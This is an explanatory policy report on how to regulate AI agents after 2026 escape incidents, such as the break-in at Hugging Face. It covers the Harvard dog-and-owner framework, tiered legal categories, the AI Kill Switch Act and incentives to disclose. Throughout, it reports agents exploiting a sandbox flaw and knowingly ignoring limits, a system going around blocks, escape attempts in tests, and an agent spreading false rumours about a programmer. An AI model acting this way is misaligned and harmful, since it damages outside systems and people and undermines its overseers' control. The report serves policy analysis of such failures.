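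Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about whether to pause. In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each position may have been reasonable for the company that held it. But each company chose its own standard, and both had a financial interest in the answer because they were preparing to go public.

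The US government has also restricted models because of their abilities, rather than because they escaped. The Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a statement by two members of Congress in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Abrupt restrictions can be hard on customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* notes that Anthropic suspended its latest models the same month it opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations.

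### The Harvard dog-and-owner framework

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph of Harvard have proposed a graded scheme that could give such decisions a common basis. It rates AI agents on how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. A domesticated agent is closely tied to a responsible person who can control it. The table uses Weinstock's examples from the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

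| | Domesticated | Wild |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent with no clear owner that can empty someone's crypto wallet |

Medieval English law regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. The Harvard group wants regulation to keep the AI equivalent of wolves away from anything dangerous, though not necessarily to eliminate them. Weinstock suggests digital "collars" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions, much as registration would. A shop could then let some agents browse but not buy.

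For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests a legal status like a corporation's, with insurance pools or government funds to pay victims. He hopes this would encourage wild agents to "self-domesticate", as some wolves are said to have done by behaving well near villages to be fed.

An agent can move between these categories without any change to its model. It becomes more dangerous if someone gives it access to money. It becomes a stray if its owner forgets about it and leaves it running after its task ends. It could become a wolf if thousands of agents delegate work to one another until nobody can trace the harm they cause to a person.

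OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in fit better as pit bulls than as wolves, because an identifiable company had built them and was running them, though *Harvard Magazine* presents the break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. For several days Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were, so it had good reason to see them as wolves. Once OpenAI came forward, there was an owner to hold responsible, even though the agents themselves had not changed.

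The main weakness of the framework is that "domesticated" combines having an answerable owner with being under control. OpenAI was answerable for its agents in July but was not controlling them. Scoring the two separately would be better, because ownership determines whom a victim can sue and control determines how urgently someone has to act. The fox is doubtful for a similar reason. If Weinstock means the coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, that agent reportedly had an operator.

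### Proportional categories in *Beyond Tools and Persons*

Ning and Ding pay much less attention to danger. They would score a system as minimal, moderate or deep in each of four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking. The pattern of scores puts it in one of three tiers:

- **Confined Actors**, such as factory robot arms and diagnostic software, have minimal social involvement and score at least moderately in only one or two dimensions. Their makers would face enhanced product liability and strict safety certification.
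- **Socially-Aware Interactors**, such as AI tutors and robots that care for the elderly, score at least moderately in three or more dimensions, including the social one. Makers and deployers would owe duties of care to the people who rely on them. The systems would have limited protections, including one against arbitrary deactivation.
- **CPST-Integrated Agents** score deeply in all four dimensions and pursue long-term goals of their own. They would have a restricted form of legal personhood. The initials stand for cyber, physical, social and thinking.

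The maker would score its own system, an accredited auditor would check the scores, and a regulator would settle disputes. The regulator would reassess a system after a major software update, after a set period such as 12 months, or when people reported a significant change in their relationships with it.

An escape is not on that list. OpenAI's research model was probably a Confined Actor before the break-in, and it would have remained one afterwards. Keeping it in that tier is more reasonable than the name suggests, because the regulator would ask whether a Confined Actor had stayed within its specified area of operation. An escape would therefore count against the maker without changing the tier. But the scheme does not specify what extra precautions the maker should then take.

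Ning and Ding admit that systems that have little contact with people may need different definitions. They would protect companion robots from deactivation for the sake of people attached to them, which is reasonable when a manufacturer wants to end an unprofitable service. But if a robot breaks into the neighbours' computers, the manufacturer should be able to switch it off first and consider people's attachment to it afterwards.

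### The AI Kill Switch Act

American law has no general procedure for ordering a company to shut down an AI system that has escaped. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. They cited that incident, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July.

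The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of the following, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
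- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate, so it might suspend a single account or shut down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which avoids destroying evidence. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and could later go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

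The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that this exclusion did not apply because Hugging Face's servers were not part of such an environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion when an agent enters an outsider's computer.

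*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to deal with intrusions immediately. He is right about this intrusion, because OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert six days after the attack had ended, when an order could only have prevented a repeat. Requiring companies to keep a working way to stop their systems would probably do more good than letting the secretary order them to use it. Thierer also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum, but that is a reason to set the minimum carefully.

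On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December about which proposals could become law. If the bill fails, Lieu will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses and he will hold a leadership post. President Trump could still veto the bill.

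### Five questions about the 2026 incidents

A regulator deciding what should happen after an escape needs to know more than that control was lost. The table gives brief answers to five questions that distinguish the incidents.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | British tests | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a working barrier exist? | Yes, until agents exploited a flaw | No | No, by AISI's choice | Yes, on the Australian side |
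| Did the system treat it as a limit? | It generally recognised the limit but ignored it | Unclear | Unclear | No, it went around the blocks |
| Who could have stopped it? | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
| Would the same model do it again? | GPT-5.6 Sol might, without safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do copies remain in use? | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, no for the research model | Yes, for released models | Yes | Not publicly known |

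The first two answers help to show whether a failure came from the system's environment or its habits. When Anthropic's models found signs of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted those signs in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic also thinks the models were reckless. But if they did not know that the systems were real, training them to obey limits would address only part of the problem. OpenAI's agents had written that Hugging Face was off limits, so repairing the sandbox would not change their willingness to ignore that limit.

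Someone who can stop a run must also be watching it to do so. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The right response is better monitoring, however the law classifies the system.

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on whether such failures recur. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting routes into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to use those routes in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and how much a result of zero shows depends on the number of tests. If Astra had made no attempts in a hypothetical 100 independent tests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, 10,000 agents that each faced the same situation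 once would make about 300 attempts.

When a system is likely to repeat a failure, preventing the repeat is more urgent if copies are in use. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the British tests, and some of Anthropic's partners also use it without cyber safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing rules for those partners. The case for a temporary restriction was stronger for Mythos 5 than for an unreleased model that its developer had already switched off.

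### The model, the running copy or the whole arrangement

These answers also depend on whether a regulator classifies the trained model, one running copy of it, or the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards.

A single running copy is too small a unit to reclassify after a failure, since most of the runs that attacked Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI knew about the attack. It is better to record bad habits for the model as a whole, because every copy of its weights carries them. But restricting the whole model is usually too broad. OpenAI says its later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, taking GPT-5.6 Sol away from an accountant who uses it to check spreadsheets would not make anyone safer.

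Permission should therefore usually depend on the whole arrangement, including the model's safeguards and the services it can reach. Anthropic's rules for outside testers, for example, apply to models with reduced cyber safeguards but not to customers using the protected versions. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment, which makes sense after hundreds of agents had coordinated through one.

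The drawback is that an operator can change the arrangement in seconds. If a regulator suspends one arrangement, the operator might replace a single tool and call the result new. The model's record should therefore follow it into every new arrangement, just as a surgeon's record follows her to a new hospital, which decides which operations she may perform. But a good record should not pass automatically to the model's next version. Astra did well in OpenAI's tests of whether it stayed within its limits, but the later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed to meet the company's standard for the same kind of behaviour.

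Yao classifies the interaction between the user and the agent instead, so the same agent could be a pure tool in one interaction and drift from its task in another. This helps in deciding who should pay for a particular harm, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding whether a test may restart, because the interaction has not happened yet.

### When a harsh response discourages disclosure

Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and that search found Anthropic's three incidents. If companies had to withdraw a model every time they disclosed an escape, they would have a strong reason to search less thoroughly and say less about what they found.

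Suppose a company discovers an escape that outsiders have only a 20% chance of detecting. If it reports the escape, a regulator withdraws the model, which costs the company $50 million. If it stays silent and gets caught, it loses the same $50 million and pays a fine. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for silence to cost more on average. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $2 million a day, a fine that large would require more than 100 days of failing to report. If the regulator suspended only the faulty test arrangement, costing the company $2 million, a fine of just over $8 million would be enough.

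The bill would let the secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but it does not promise a milder shutdown order in return. It also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. This exemption should make companies more willing to report, but other laboratories might learn nothing from the confidential reports. Anthropic learned a great deal from OpenAI's report because it was public. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing how an escape happened while withholding the company's name and the technical details of the flaw.

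A company that promptly reports a failure should pay a smaller fine, but it should not be allowed to keep running an arrangement that is likely to fail again.
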